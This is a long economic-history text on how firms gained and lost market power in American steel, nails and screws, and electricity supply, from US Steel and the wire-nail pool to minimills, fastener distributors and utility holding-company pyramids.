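By 1900, mergers had put many kinds of finished steel under the control of one firm each, and those firms threatened Carnegie. Reback's *Merger for Monopoly* describes how the companies under the banker J. P. Morgan and the promoter William H. Moore began to buy less of his steel. One of them, American Steel Hoop, cut its purchases from at least 15,000 tons a month to 3,000. Carnegie prepared to make finished goods himself, starting with steel tubes, where Morgan's National Tube had 90 percent of the market. In June 1900 he asked his managers whether they should accept percentages in pools or take business at the best price they could get and "run the works full".

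Morgan disliked price wars, and Carnegie could win one because he had the lowest costs. In December, Carnegie's deputy Charles Schwab described an industry organized around one integrated company in a dinner speech in New York. Morgan spoke with Schwab afterward, and by early February Morgan and Carnegie had agreed on a price for Carnegie Steel. The United States Steel Corporation combined Carnegie Steel, two other large makers of crude steel and most of the finishing monopolies. It was the first American company capitalized at more than $1 billion.

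Reback gives the three crude-steel makers' shares as 18, 15 and 12 percent. Combining them raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by 1,332 points, more than thirteen times the increase at which American regulators now presume harm in a highly concentrated market. By Reback's account, the new company had about 60 percent of the country's basic steel capacity. Berglund put its share at somewhat less than 65 percent of ingots, less than half of most finished goods, and 65 to 75 percent of wire nails and tinplate.

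Efficient scale does not explain the size of US Steel, which had a nominal capital of $1.4 billion. Critics thought half of this was "watered", meaning not backed by real assets. But even the $700 million at which its parts had been capitalized was fourteen times the $50 million that Berglund's steel official considered enough. Berglund concluded that the largest mergers were meant to control the market.

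Reback tested this by measuring how far share prices moved beyond what the whole market explained in the ten weeks after the first newspaper rumors of the merger. A merger meant only to sell overpriced shares to the public should not have changed the value of any other company. A more efficient US Steel would have hurt its rivals and helped its customers. A monopoly would have helped rivals even more than its own members, because rivals could sell at the higher price without restricting their output.

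| Reason for the merger | Companies that joined | Rival steelmakers | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| To sell overpriced shares | No change | No change | No change |
| To gain a monopoly | Rise | Rise by more | Fall |
| To lower costs | Rise | Fall | Rise |
| What Reback found | Up 16.6 percent | Up 23.8 percent | No significant change |

The gain in rivals' shares is hard to explain if the merger only lowered costs. But the test leaves out Carnegie Steel, the merger's most important member, because it had no publicly traded shares. Investors may also have bid up rivals' shares because they hoped US Steel would buy those companies too. And customers' shares did not fall, although the monopoly explanation predicts that they would.

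### Why US Steel lost half its share

McCraw and Reinhardt (1989), in *Losing to Win*, report that US Steel had two-thirds of the American market in 1901 and one-third by the 1930s. Neither a court nor a new technology broke it up. One explanation is that the company held a price umbrella over its rivals, meaning it kept its price high enough for them to expand by undercutting it. Suppose US Steel and a rival can both make a ton of rails for $20, and US Steel charges $28. The rival can charge $27, sell all it can make and use the profit to build another mill. US Steel still earns $8 on each ton, but its share shrinks. This may even be the most profitable policy. If the market doubled while its share halved, US Steel would sell as many tons as before, still at a high price.

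Berglund's account, written six years after the merger, partly fits this. US Steel kept rails at $28 through booms and slumps. In 1901 it charged European buyers only $23 for delivered rails. If $23 covered its marginal cost, its home price was at least 1.2 times that cost. But in good years the company also held down the prices of finished goods to discourage newcomers. When demand for steel plate soared in 1901 and 1902, it charged about $1.60 per hundred pounds, a little over half what the plate pool had charged in 1899. Even then, its share of national output was not rising, and in some important lines it was falling. The company had some advantages in ore, but its size alone did not make its steel cheaper.

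McCraw and Reinhardt consider the decline consistent with economic theory about how a dominant firm sets its prices and capacity, but they found too little data for formal tests. They put more weight on the people in charge, arguing that chairman Elbert Gary's desire for stable prices, his fear of antitrust suits, and the company's weak organization kept US Steel from pursuing profit as single-mindedly as the theory assumes. These explanations can all be true. Gary's desire for stability was a reason to keep prices at a level that protected rivals, and his fear of the courts was a reason not to crush or buy them. Weak organization would have made it harder to win customers back by cutting costs.

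US Steel did take antitrust law seriously, as its dealings in ore show. In October 1906 it leased the last big block of ore land on Minnesota's Mesabi Range that no mining company held, from interests controlled by the Great Northern Railway. Berglund thought the lease gave US Steel about 80 percent of the ore in the Lake Superior region, and many people then and later saw it as an attempt at foreclosure, or depriving rivals of an input they needed. US Steel did stand to gain from high ore prices. Its own mills paid for ore only on paper, so a high market price hurt mainly the mills that had to buy it.

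*United States Steel's Acquisition of the Great Northern Ore Properties* (Mullin and Mullin, 1996) argues that the lease instead made steel cheaper. Most of the land was undeveloped, so the railway had to build lines and docks and US Steel had to open mines. Each investment would be worth little if the other company withdrew, so neither would invest much without a long commitment from the other. The lease required US Steel to mine at least 750,000 tons in 1907, with the minimum rising each year to 8.25 million tons in 1917, which would be odd if the company wanted to keep ore off the market.

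The statistical evidence comes from the share prices of railroads, which bought a great deal of steel. If investors had expected the lease to cause foreclosure and raise steel prices, these shares should have fallen when it became public. They rose significantly. But railroads also carried ore and steel, so investors may have been hoping for more freight. The guaranteed tonnage is stronger evidence, and it suggests that foreclosure was unlikely to be the main purpose of this lease. It is less informative about the huge ore reserves that US Steel already owned.

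In October 1911 US Steel announced that it would end the lease in 1915, the earliest date the contract allowed. A congressional committee was investigating the company, and the Department of Justice was about to sue to break it up. Most observers thought the company was trying to prevent the suit, but the department sued that same month. US Steel eventually won in the Supreme Court.

Control of ore was less useful to US Steel than it looked in 1901. The open-hearth furnace made Alabama's ore usable for steel, and US Steel's 1907 lease of Great Northern ore land encouraged northern investors to put money into Alabama. But the owners of good ore land gained whichever steelmaker was ahead. Before 1901 Carnegie had paid landowners 15 to 35 cents a ton to mine their ore. Under the 1907 lease the Great Northern interests got 85 cents a ton, rising by 3.4 cents each year, and the railway charged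 another 80 cents to carry the ore to the lake. The price of one common type of ore rose from $2.75 a ton in 1901 to $4.10 in the fall of 1906, while the price of rails did not change.

### Minimills

Big integrated mills, which make steel from ore, dominated the industry until the 1960s, when minimills began to take their business. A minimill melts scrap steel in an electric furnace, so it needs no blast furnace, coke or iron ore. Before then, electric furnaces had mostly made specialty steels. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2013) studied the change in *Reallocation and Technology*, using confidential census records of American steel plants from 1963 to 2002. The average integrated plant in their data shipped $647 million of steel a year in 1997 dollars, compared with $153 million for the average minimill.

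The smaller efficient scale let new companies enter even though steel shipments had fallen by more than half, in dollars, between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. A similar slump in the 1890s had ended in mergers, but this time plants that opened between 1982 and 1992 had 20 percent of the market, compared with 5 percent for new plants in the previous two decades. Most of the new plants were minimills, and most of those that closed were integrated. Scrap was abundant in the United States, and minimills could replace it with a processed iron ore, so no one could shut them out by controlling their raw material, as American Tin Plate had done to the dipperies.

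Minimills started with simple products. They made 24 percent of the country's hot-rolled bar (the category that includes the reinforcing rods in concrete) in 1977, 40 percent in 1982 and 81 percent in 2002. Sheet steel for cars and appliances was harder to make. Minimills learned to make some kinds after the mid-1980s, but in 1997 they still made only 15 percent of hot-rolled sheet.

The real price of steel fell by half between 1982 and 2000. Prices of bars and ingots fell about 10 percent more than the price of sheet between 1982 and 1984, as minimills gained share in those products. Integrated companies lost their bar business, and their less productive plants closed. The surviving plants often specialized in sheet. By 2002 integrated plants were on average as productive as minimills, more because plants closed and output shifted between plants than because individual plants improved.

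### How much of the saving buyers got

Collard-Wexler and De Loecker could not observe marginal cost, so they inferred markups from the materials that plants bought. Their formula is

markup = β × (sales ÷ spending on materials)

Here β is the percentage by which output rises when a plant uses 1 percent more materials with the same labor and machines. The economists estimated it from the plants' records of inputs and output, after adjusting for differences in the prices the plants paid and received.

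A hypothetical mill has $100 million of sales, spends $50 million on materials and has a β of 0.6. To make 1 percent more steel, it needs about 1.67 percent more materials, which cost $0.83 million. The extra steel sells for $1 million. The markup is 1 divided by 0.83, or 1.2, and the formula gives the same answer.

By this measure, the average markup of minimills fell from 1.8 in 1963 to 1.1 in 2002, or by about 39 percent. That of integrated producers fell from 1.4 to about 1.2, or by about 14 percent. The paper's introduction describes the drop as 50 percent, which is more than either figure.

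The early minimills resemble the firm in the last section that alone had a cheaper process. The price depended on the costs of integrated mills, so minimills kept the savings from their process. As more minimills opened and integrated mills left the bar market, minimills had to compete with plants like their own, and their markup fell below that of the companies they had displaced. A markup of 1.1 also leaves little to cover the cost of the plant itself, so the minimills ended up with only modest market power.

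The formula treats β as constant over forty years. If steelmaking had changed so that materials contributed more to output, β would have risen, and the estimated fall in markups would be too large. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker found that materials' share of total cost was fairly stable, which makes a large error of this kind less likely. Imports also grew over the period, so minimills may not have caused the whole fall in markups, but the sharper fall among bar makers suggests that minimills mattered a great deal.

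The economists estimated that the steel buyers of 1963 would have been $17 billion to $23 billion a year better off, in 1997 dollars, with the prices of 2002. The range depends on how strongly demand responds to price. They attributed 51 percent of the fall in prices to minimills because that was minimills' share of the industry's productivity growth. The gain from minimills was therefore $9 billion to $11 billion a year, or 13 to 16 percent of the industry's sales. The economists call the calculation crude, and it leaves out the losses of some 400,000 workers who left the industry. The buyers were mostly builders and manufacturers, so the estimate does not show how much of the gain reached the people who bought houses and cars.

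### Who holds the industry now

Nucor, which grew by melting scrap in electric furnaces, is now the largest steelmaker in the United States. Nucor, Cleveland-Cliffs, Steel Dynamics and US Steel together make most of the country's steel, and electric furnaces produce about 70 percent of it. Cleveland-Cliffs bought two of the other big integrated steelmakers in 2020, and only it and US Steel still run American blast furnaces. Cheap entry therefore ended the old leaders' dominance, but the industry is still concentrated. A minimill can be efficient at a small scale, but one company can build or buy many of them.

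In June 2025 Nippon Steel of Japan bought US Steel for about $15 billion. As a condition of the deal, the US government received a "golden share", which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as closing plants or moving production abroad. The government sells no steel, so this power would not appear in any measure of market concentration.

China made a little over half of the world's steel in 2025, and the United States made about 4 percent. The largest Chinese company, Baowu, makes about 7 percent, so production looks highly concentrated by country but not by company. American buyers, however, have limited access to foreign steel. In June 2025 the United States raised its tariff on most imported steel to 50 percent, which gives American steelmakers some of the protection that rail makers had in the 1880s.

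## Nails and screws: pools, patents and imports

Steelmakers sold much of their cheap steel to firms that made small, simple products such as nails. Until about 1820, blacksmiths made many nails by hand, hammering about one a minute from an iron rod. Nails were valuable enough in the 1700s that people sometimes burned down abandoned buildings to recover them. American inventors began to patent machines that cut nails from thin strips of iron in the 1770s and 1780s. Wire nails, which machines make by cutting wire from a coil and adding a point and a head, spread in the 1880s and are still the most common kind. A machine now makes about 500 nails a minute and one worker can run seven machines, so by Sichel's estimate a minute of labor yields 3,500 times as many nails as it did by hand.

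### Why nails became cheaper

Most of the tenfold fall in the real price of nails came in 1821–1860 and 1881–1930. Sichel worked out how much each cause contributed, using this relation:

change in price = weighted average of changes in input prices − growth in productivity

The weights are the inputs' shares of total cost. Productivity here means output per unit of all inputs combined, so it rises when a factory makes more nails from the same iron, labor, fuel and machines.

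| Effect on the real price of nails, in percentage points a year | 1821–1860 | 1881–1930 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher productivity | −2.60 | −2.31 |
| Cheaper iron and steel | −0.75 | −1.30 |
| Higher wages | +0.84 | +0.62 |
| Other inputs | +0.62 | +0.09 |
| Total change in price | −1.89 | −2.89 |

Better ways of making nails therefore lowered the price more than cheap metal did, even in the years when Bessemer and open-hearth steel replaced iron. Sichel measures productivity as what remains after accounting for the inputs, so it includes any error in the other figures. The method also assumes perfect competition, so if nail makers widened their profit margins, the calculation would show a fall in productivity. This is one reason to average over decades. But the pattern barely changed when Sichel tried different cost shares, and the gap is too large for small errors to explain.

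Sichel cites research on American manufacturing between 1813 and 1897 that attributes about a third of the gain in productivity to mechanization itself. Much of the rest came from changes that a firm has trouble keeping to itself, such as giving each worker a narrower task.

### What cheap nails did for builders

In 1810 Americans spent about 0.4 percent of gross domestic product on nails, a little more than the share that households spent on personal computers in 2019. By 2017 the share spent on nails had fallen below 0.01 percent.

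Americans spent 0.4 percent of their income on nails in 1810, so even free nails would have saved them only that much. Larger gains had to come from what people built with nails. Construction was 16 percent of the economy in 1839. If the balloon frame, which needed a great many nails, had cut the cost of all building by a hypothetical 5 percent, the saving would have been 0.8 percent of national income, twice the share spent on nails in 1810.

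Sichel does not estimate who got this saving. No firm controlled the balloon frame, and a carpenter needed little capital to use it, so competing builders probably passed most of the saving on to their customers. Owners of scarce building lots may have taken some of it.

### The cut-nail makers of Wheeling

Some nail makers did gain power for a time. The most successful were six mills around Wheeling, West Virginia. Loveday's *Technology, Cost Accounting, and Management in the Cut Nail Industry* follows their history from the Civil War. The price of a keg of nails rose from $3.13 in 1860 to $7.08 in 1865, but most of the mills had to buy their pig iron, which was expensive and often unavailable. Only Woodward & Bailey, which had its own blast furnace, made very large profits. Nail prices dropped after the war while iron stayed expensive, and in 1869 a partner in another of the mills concluded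 that all the profit in the iron business was in the furnace.

The other mills then built furnaces too. By 1875 the six mills made almost 40 percent of the country's nails. They sold a keg for $2.85 and earned 35 cents on it, while competitors were going bankrupt at $3.42.

The Wheeling firms kept unusually careful accounts and learned from them that taxes, interest and similar costs were lower per keg when a mill ran full. The Western Nail Association, a group of manufacturers, was trying to keep prices up by limiting supply. From 1878 the Wheeling firms consistently voted for lower prices, and they sometimes paid the association's fines rather than shut down.

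In April 1885 the Wheeling firms took control of the association, and in May it cut nailers' wages by almost 20 percent. The nailers went on strike for nearly a year. The manufacturers won, but the strike caused a shortage of cut nails that gave wire nails an opening. The Wheeling firms had invested heavily in cut-nail machinery and chose not to make wire nails. Their great influence over the rest of the cut-nail industry did not protect them against a substitute from outside it.

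A wire nail holds only about half as well as a cut nail, but it is thinner, so a pound contained about 150 two-inch wire nails, compared with 85 cut ones. Each wire nail was therefore cheaper to buy and ship, even though wire nails cost more per pound. Their share of American nail output rose from less than a fifth in 1888 to almost three-quarters in 1895.

### The wire-nail pool

An 1897 article by Charles Edgerton, reprinted in Ripley's *Trusts, Pools and Corporations* (1905), describes how the wire-nail makers came to form a pool. The average price of a keg of wire nails fell from $10 in 1880 to $1.60 in 1894, and by early 1895 the makers were complaining of ruin. Edgerton suspected that they were exaggerating, because the largest companies made their own wire and could hardly be losing much while small firms that bought wire on the open market stayed in business. But profits were no longer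 easy, and when John Parks of Boston, who had already organized pools of tack makers, proposed one for nails, the makers joined.

The pool began work in the last week of May 1895. Each month it set a price and a total output for the following month, and gave each mill a share of that output based on its past sales, past production and number of machines. A mill could sell its allotment to another member but could not exceed it. Members paid everything they earned above an assumed cost into a common fund, which the pool divided among them by the same shares. An inspector at each mill had the right to read every account book and letter.

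Makers quoted a base price for the largest nails and added a fixed list of extras for smaller ones, so newspapers that reported only the base price made the rise look too large. A better measure is the price of a keg of eight-penny nails, a common size, which rose from $1.45 in early May 1895 to $2.65 in August and $3.15 in May 1896. The price of steel billets also jumped by more than 60 percent in 1895, but by mid-December it was within 10 percent of where it had started, while nails continued to get more expensive.

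Buyers everywhere paid the Pittsburgh price plus freight from Pittsburgh. A customer in Anderson, Indiana, paid that freight even on nails from the mill in his own town. The pool also paid wholesalers a rebate of ten cents a keg after six months if they had neither bought from outsiders nor sold below its price.

Keeping outsiders from adding to the supply was harder. The pool paid owners of idle nail machines not to run them, and paid machine makers to refuse orders from nonmembers. A company that entered the business in the autumn of 1896 could not get all the machines it wanted. The wire-nail pool also gave large sums to the cut-nail makers' own pool to keep old cut-nail machines out of use. In June 1896 it persuaded two Pittsburgh companies to stop making nails, and later bought off several more.

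Foreign nails also threatened the pool. Wholesalers estimated that German and Belgian nails would have cost 50 to 70 cents a keg less than the pool's highest price, even after a 25 percent duty. Only one large shipment arrived, of about 5,000 kegs. An importer had to order well ahead, and the pool could ruin him by cutting its price before the nails landed. Edgerton thought that without the duty the pool would have had to settle for a much smaller price increase, if it had formed at all.

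### Why the nail pool lasted eighteen months

Demand fell much further than the makers expected. They had produced almost 500,000 kegs a month in 1895. The trade press put total sales in June 1896 at 90,000, though a pool insider doubted that its members ever sold less than 150,000 in a month. Wholesalers had stocked up before the price rose, so nail use fell less than sales. But retailers said customers were putting off building and repairs. One company that employed about 1,000 people at full capacity cut its workforce to about 300.

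The pool could raise the makers' profits even though they sold far fewer nails. As a rough estimate, suppose $1.45 just covered the cost of a keg of eight-penny nails, and the cost was the same in 1896. The makers would have earned nothing on the 500,000 kegs they sold each month before the pool. At $3.15, they would have earned $1.70 a keg, or $255,000 a month on 150,000 kegs. Payments to outsiders used up a very large part of this gain, especially in the later months.

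Those payments kept growing because nail making was easy to enter. Edgerton estimated that anyone with $10,000 and six weeks could become a manufacturer. A small factory's costs were only slightly higher than those of the great mills. By July 1896 outsiders were making an estimated 25,000 kegs a month. Wholesalers in Chicago began selling below the official price in September, and by November the pool's members were doing the same. The pool dissolved on December 1.

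A man connected with the pool thought that a smaller price increase would have ended it sooner. He argued that if the makers had raised the price by 25 cents, others would have expected the profit to last and entered the business. Raising it by $1.50, he said, convinced them that the pool would soon collapse, so few entered during the first year. He was probably partly right, since a newcomer has to keep recovering the cost of his machines after the price drops. But the argument also helped him defend his own policy, and no one can check what would have happened with the smaller increase.

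The eighteen months of high prices left the industry with hundreds of new machines. Many soon stopped, but they could restart at a week's notice, which made another pool harder to organize. A man who had helped form the pool thought bankruptcies did not solve the problem: "But I tell you plants don't die." New owners would reopen a failed mill free of its old debts.

### American Steel and Wire

Over the next two years the makers turned to merger, as other steel firms were doing. The American Steel and Wire Company, formed in New Jersey in January 1899, combined the leading producers of wire, wire nails and wire fencing. In its petition in *United States of America vs. United States Steel Corporation and Others* (1911), the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the company controlled about four-fifths of the country's nails and wire fencing and almost all of its barbed wire, and that nails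 cost more than twice as much in 1900 as in 1897. The merger does not account for the whole increase, because 1897 was a year of very low prices and steel prices rose generally in 1899.

Unlike the pool, the new company could undercut rival nail makers while charging them more for their materials. Nails start as steel billets, which mills roll into rods and draw into wire, and the small nail factories bought their wire or rods from others. According to a 1900 report in *American Steel and Wire Co*, an entry in the online industrial history Grace's Guide, the company set a high price on rods and billets and raised the price of finished goods less. Suppose an efficient outsider needs 40 cents to turn a keg's worth of wire into nails. If the company sells that wire for $2.00 and its own nails for $2.20, the outsider loses 20 cents a keg. The company can accept a thin margin on nails because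 it earns its profit on the wire.

Demand still limited what the company could charge. In April 1900 it shut twelve mills, putting about ten thousand people out of work, and then cut the prices of wire and nails by about 25 percent. The company said it had more goods than it could sell, according to a contemporary newspaper report, *The Wire Trust*. The next year it became part of US Steel. Berglund estimated US Steel's share of wire nails at a little below four-fifths, so other makers may already have been regaining ground, though the two estimates may not cover exactly the same products.

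### How Nettlefolds kept its hold on British screws

Wood screws are also small, cheap pieces of iron or steel, but one company dominated the British market for decades. Early machine-made screws had blunt ends. In 1846 the New York inventor Thomas Sloane patented a screw whose thread ran all the way to a sharp point, along with a process for making it. The Tools & Trades History Society's *Another Turn of the Wood Screw* explains that he patented the shape of the screw itself. So a rival could not get around the patent by inventing a different machine.

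Sloane asked £30,000 for the British rights, and the screw maker Nettlefolds bought them in 1854. John Nettlefold's brother-in-law Joseph Chamberlain put in £10,000, and more later, towards the patent, the machinery and a factory at Smethwick, near Birmingham (Grace's Guide). The £10,000 was worth about $49,000, nearly five times what Edgerton thought a newcomer to wire nails needed forty years later. The factory had 600 employees by 1864.

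The same patent did not produce a monopoly in America, where Sloane licensed it to two companies and a third was already making a different pointed screw. In France, the manufacturer Japy seems to have obtained its own license and was making pointed screws by 1856. Nettlefolds' advantage was that it alone held the British rights.

British patents lasted fourteen years, so Sloane's 1847 patent should have expired around 1861. The patent cannot be the whole explanation, because Nettlefolds stayed dominant long after that. The patent gave the company a head start, during which it learned to build its own screw machines. Nettlefolds also sold machines, mostly to Europe, so it cared less about keeping the technology secret than about staying ahead at home.

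Nettlefolds also gained market power by buying rival screw makers and suppliers of iron and wire. Grace's Guide describes the result as a virtual monopoly of the British trade. When the Birmingham Screw Company opened a modern factory nearby, Nettlefolds absorbed it in 1879 or 1880, along with a Manchester firm. The business had already made its owners rich. The younger Joseph Chamberlain, later a famous politician, sold his interest in 1874 for more than £120,000 (Grace's Guide).

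The nail pool bought out rivals too, but it had to keep doing so because new ones could start cheaply. A screw factory needed costlier machines and more skill to run them, so buying out a screw maker removed a competitor that nobody was likely to replace soon. This difference in entry costs probably mattered more than the patent, although the patent explains why Nettlefolds, rather than another firm, got ahead.

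Nettlefolds' power was mostly confined to Britain, and German and American firms took some of its business elsewhere. Even in Britain it was not completely safe from imports, since there was no tariff on screws. Macrosty (1907), in *The Trust Movement in British Industry*, says that in 1902, facing strong competition, Nettlefolds merged with the steel and bolt maker Guest, Keen to control its raw materials and keep the profits its suppliers had been making. Guest, Keen merged to end the competition between the two companies, which sold many similar goods.

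The combined company's annual profits averaged about £419,000 over the next five years, and the best year exceeded the worst by only £43,000. Those figures include coal, steel and bolts, so they don't show how much came from screws. The company's later purchases included four bolt and nut makers in Darlaston, according to *Birmingham and the West Midlands*, a chapter in a later study of British companies.

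### Imports after 1950

By 1950 manufacturers in many countries knew how to make ordinary wire nails. Imports' share of American nail use began to climb in the 1950s and reached about 70 percent by the 1980s, then fell somewhat. Sichel notes that imports rose earlier for nails than for many other manufactured goods. The rise ended any prospect of an American firm or pool controlling the price of basic nails, unless the government kept foreign nails out.

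The surviving American makers moved to products that were harder to replace. Maze Nails, one of the few left, lists 110 varieties, not counting sizes and colors. Some have rust-resistant coatings, and others have rings around the shank that grip the wood. By the 2000s the American military was having trouble finding basic hardware made in the United States.

The price statistics for American-made nails are misleading because they increasingly tracked special nails, while ordinary nails came from abroad and got cheaper. The real price of American-made nails rose by about 1.6 percent a year between 1931 and 2018, and productivity appeared to fall. From 1974 to 2018, the real price of imported nails, screws and similar hardware fell by almost 60 percent.

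Nails are now such a small part of the cost of building that users will pay more for convenient ones. Sichel compared a hammer with a nail gun, using 2020 prices and a wage of $25 an hour. A nail packed for a gun cost 1.5 cents, about twice as much as a loose nail. But a worker could drive 20 nails a minute with the gun and only 6 with the hammer, so the cost of a nail in place, including labor, was 3.6 cents with the gun and 7.7 cents with the hammer. Sellers of labor-saving nails can therefore charge somewhat more, as long as other sellers do not offer equally good ones.

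### Who has power in fasteners now

China exports more fasteners than any other country, but thousands of Chinese firms make them, and most sell standard grades that factories elsewhere can also make. In 2008 the United States put antidumping duties, which are meant to offset unfairly low prices, on nails from China. Other countries filled the gap, and in 2015 the United States added duties on nails from South Korea, Malaysia, Oman, Taiwan and Vietnam. The 50 percent steel tariff of June 2025 also covers nails, screws and bolts. It lets American makers charge more, much as the duty of 1895 helped the pool, but they still have to compete with one another.

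Distributors are often in a stronger position than these factories. Fastenal, the best-known American one, had sales of about $8.2 billion in 2025, about 30 percent of them from fasteners. It puts bins and vending machines in its customers' factories, refills them and tracks what the customers use. A bolt may cost a few cents, but an assembly line can stop without it, so customers care more about having the bolt than about its price. A customer who leaves has to replace the bins, the stock records and the routine for reordering.

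For every $100 of sales in 2025, Fastenal spent about $55 on goods and on getting them to customers. Dividing sales by that cost gives 1.8, much higher than the 1.1 that Collard-Wexler and De Loecker found for minimills. This is not a true markup, because Fastenal also pays the people who look after the bins. About $20 of the $100 was left after those expenses, which is still a lot for a distributor.

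Würth, a German family company, has more than twice Fastenal's sales, at a little over €20 billion in 2025, but its operating profit was only about 5 percent of sales in 2024. Being a large distributor is therefore not enough to earn Fastenal's margins. Both companies also have many smaller competitors.

Fastener makers have the most market power in aerospace. An aircraft manufacturer has to approve both the bolt and the factory that makes it, and approving a new supplier can take years. A few companies, including Howmet Aerospace, Precision Castparts and the French firm LISI, hold most of these approvals. Howmet's fastener division sold about $1.7 billion of products in 2025 and earned about 30 percent of that before interest, taxes and depreciation.

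In February 2025 a fire destroyed much of a Precision Castparts fastener plant near Philadelphia. Aircraft makers had to rely on their stocks and other approved suppliers, because an ordinary bolt factory could not replace the lost supply, however low its costs. That December, Howmet agreed to buy another aerospace fastener maker, Consolidated Aerospace Manufacturing, for about $1.8 billion.

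## Electricity supply: local monopoly, holding companies and regulation

Unlike a newcomer to nail making, who could start small and ship his nails anywhere, an electricity supplier needed a power station and a network of wires, and it could sell only to buildings its wires reached. Thomas Edison's company opened the first modern American station on Pearl Street, New York, in September 1882. It had 59 customers, who paid about 24 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour. Prices fell steadily through the 1890s and for decades afterward.

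| Year | Price per kilowatt-hour, in cents of the day | Share of the fuel's heat turned into electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1882 (Pearl Street) | 24 | 2.5% |
| About 1900 (US homes) | just under 17 | 3.7% |
| 1932 (US homes) | 5.6 | 16.5% |
| 1941 (US homes) | 3.7 | 18.3% |

Adjusted for consumer prices, which rose by more than half, the price of electricity fell by about four-fifths between 1900 and 1932. Greater fuel efficiency explains little of this. With coal at $3 a ton, the fuel for a kilowatt-hour cost about 1 cent in 1902 and a quarter of a cent in 1932. Most of the fall came from lower plant and wire costs, which depended on the size of the supplier.

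### Why large suppliers were cheaper

A boiler that is twice as large in every dimension needs roughly four times as much metal but holds eight times as much steam, so large plants cost less per unit of output. Steam turbines, which replaced piston engines after 1900, allowed much larger machines. Lyon and Wilson (2012), in *Capture or contract?*, estimate that a power plant in 1917 had to generate at least 200,000 megawatt-hours a year to reach efficient scale, enough for about a third of the people in an average state. Edison's direct current could serve customers only within about a mile of the station. Transformers could raise the voltage of alternating current for transmission and lower it at the other end, so one plant could supply many towns.

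The cost of wiring also favored a single supplier. If a network for a district of 100 houses costs $1,000 a year, one company needs $10 from each house to pay for it. If two companies each wire the whole district and get half the customers, each needs $20 per house. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one producer can serve it more cheaply than two could.

A larger supplier could also use its plant more fully. Electricity was too expensive to store, so a company needed enough capacity to meet the year's highest demand, and much of that capacity was idle the rest of the time. The load factor is average output divided by peak output. Suppose a station with a peak output of 1,000 kilowatts costs $30,000 a year in interest and upkeep, plus 1 cent in coal and labor per kilowatt-hour.

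| Load factor | Output per year | Plant cost per kilowatt-hour | Total cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.75 million kilowatt-hours | 1.7 cents | 2.7 cents |
| 60% | 5.26 million kilowatt-hours | 0.6 cents | 1.6 cents |

A company raised its load factor by finding customers who used power at different times. If shops need 1,000 kilowatts at six in the evening and 100 at noon, and a factory needs 900 at noon and 100 at six, separate suppliers need 1,900 kilowatts of capacity between them, while one supplier serving both needs 1,100. The company with the most customers usually had the best mix, so it could undercut a smaller rival that used identical machines.

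### How power stations replaced factories' own generators

Devine explains in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) that the Edison company promoted electric motors in the 1880s because motors ran by day and lamps by night, so supplying the motors cost little extra and promised large profits. In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell reported that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for users who needed only a little power, because small steam engines wasted fuel. Large factories still did better making power with their own engines.

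As utilities' costs fell, they won over the larger factories. Utilities generated about 42 percent of American electricity in 1902, 59 percent in 1917 and 80 percent in 1932, and factories, mines and railways generated most of the rest. *The Central Station and the Isolated Plant*, from the economics blog Knowledge Problem, adds that running a private plant could still be the better choice in some cases, so large users had reason to reconsider whenever technology or fuel prices changed.

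That option gave factories bargaining power that households lacked. Many utilities charged large customers one fee for their peak demand and another for each kilowatt-hour, which made power cheap for a factory that ran steadily. The economic historian John Neufeld argued in 1987 that the aim was price discrimination, because factories that ran steadily were also the ones most able to generate their own power. Households paid more partly because they were costlier to serve and partly because they had no other source of electricity.

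### Samuel Insull's strategy

Samuel Insull, Edison's former secretary, took over the Chicago Edison Company in 1892, when it was one of many small suppliers in the city. He bought competitors, built larger stations, and cut prices to attract customers who would use power when demand was otherwise low. Streetcar companies were especially valuable customers. In 1903 Insull opened the Fisk Street station, whose steam turbines were far larger than any American utility had run before. By 1929 his Chicago company had installed its millionth meter.

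Insull also controlled access to equipment. According to his biographer Forrest McDonald, a group of Chicago aldermen granted a franchise to a new company, Commonwealth Electric, in 1897, expecting Insull to pay them well to get rid of it. But Insull had already secured exclusive rights to buy the leading manufacturers' equipment for use in Chicago, so the new company could not get generators and he bought it cheaply.

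Such episodes help explain why Insull asked for regulation. In 1898 he told the industry's trade association that each utility should have an exclusive territory and that a state body should set its prices. A utility cannot move its wires once it has laid them, so after the money was spent a city could threaten to license a competitor or cut rates. Many cities made such threats, sometimes to extract bribes. A state commission promised utilities protection from these threats, from rival suppliers, and from voters who wanted the city to own the system.

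Massachusetts set up a commission in 1887. Wisconsin and Georgia followed in 1907, and 22 more states adopted regulation between 1911 and 1915. Other states copied the Wisconsin law. According to a Cato Institute article on the history of electricity regulation, it let the state's commission fix rates, keep out new suppliers, and control new capacity and the sale of securities.

Commissions generally set prices so that

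revenue = operating costs + allowed rate of return × value of the plant

A utility with operating costs of $8 million a year, a plant worth $100 million and an allowed return of 7 percent could collect $15 million a year. The formula limits profit but gives the company a reason to overstate the value of its plant. If the commission accepts a value of $130 million for the same plant, customers pay another $2.1 million a year.

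Platt (1991), in *The Electric City*, argues that business decisions, public policy and customers' preferences produced the monopoly utility, and that the technology did not make it inevitable. Small private systems competed with the central stations into the 1910s. Still, the cost advantages of size would probably have led to one network per district under almost any policy, but they do not explain why a single company came to control utilities in dozens of states.

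### How a pyramid of holding companies worked

A holding company controls other companies by owning their shares. Suppose a utility financed $100 million of assets with $50 million of bonds, $25 million of non-voting preferred stock and $25 million of voting common stock. A buyer needs just over half of the voting stock, about $12.5 million, to control it. That buyer can be a holding company that raised its $12.5 million in the same proportions, and another company can control that holding company in the same way.

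| Company | Assets | Voting stock | Cost of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | $100 million | $25 million | $12.5 million |
| Holding company | $12.5 million | $3.1 million | $1.6 million |
| Top holding company | $1.6 million | $0.4 million | $0.2 million |

Someone with $200,000 therefore controls $100 million of power plants and wires, and with $2 million could control ten such utilities. Real pyramids came close to this. According to *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), a study by the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the owners of common stock worth less than 1 percent of the assets controlled five whole systems in 1931. Some pyramids had as many as ten layers of ownership, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *The Public Utilities Holding Company Act of 1996* (1996).

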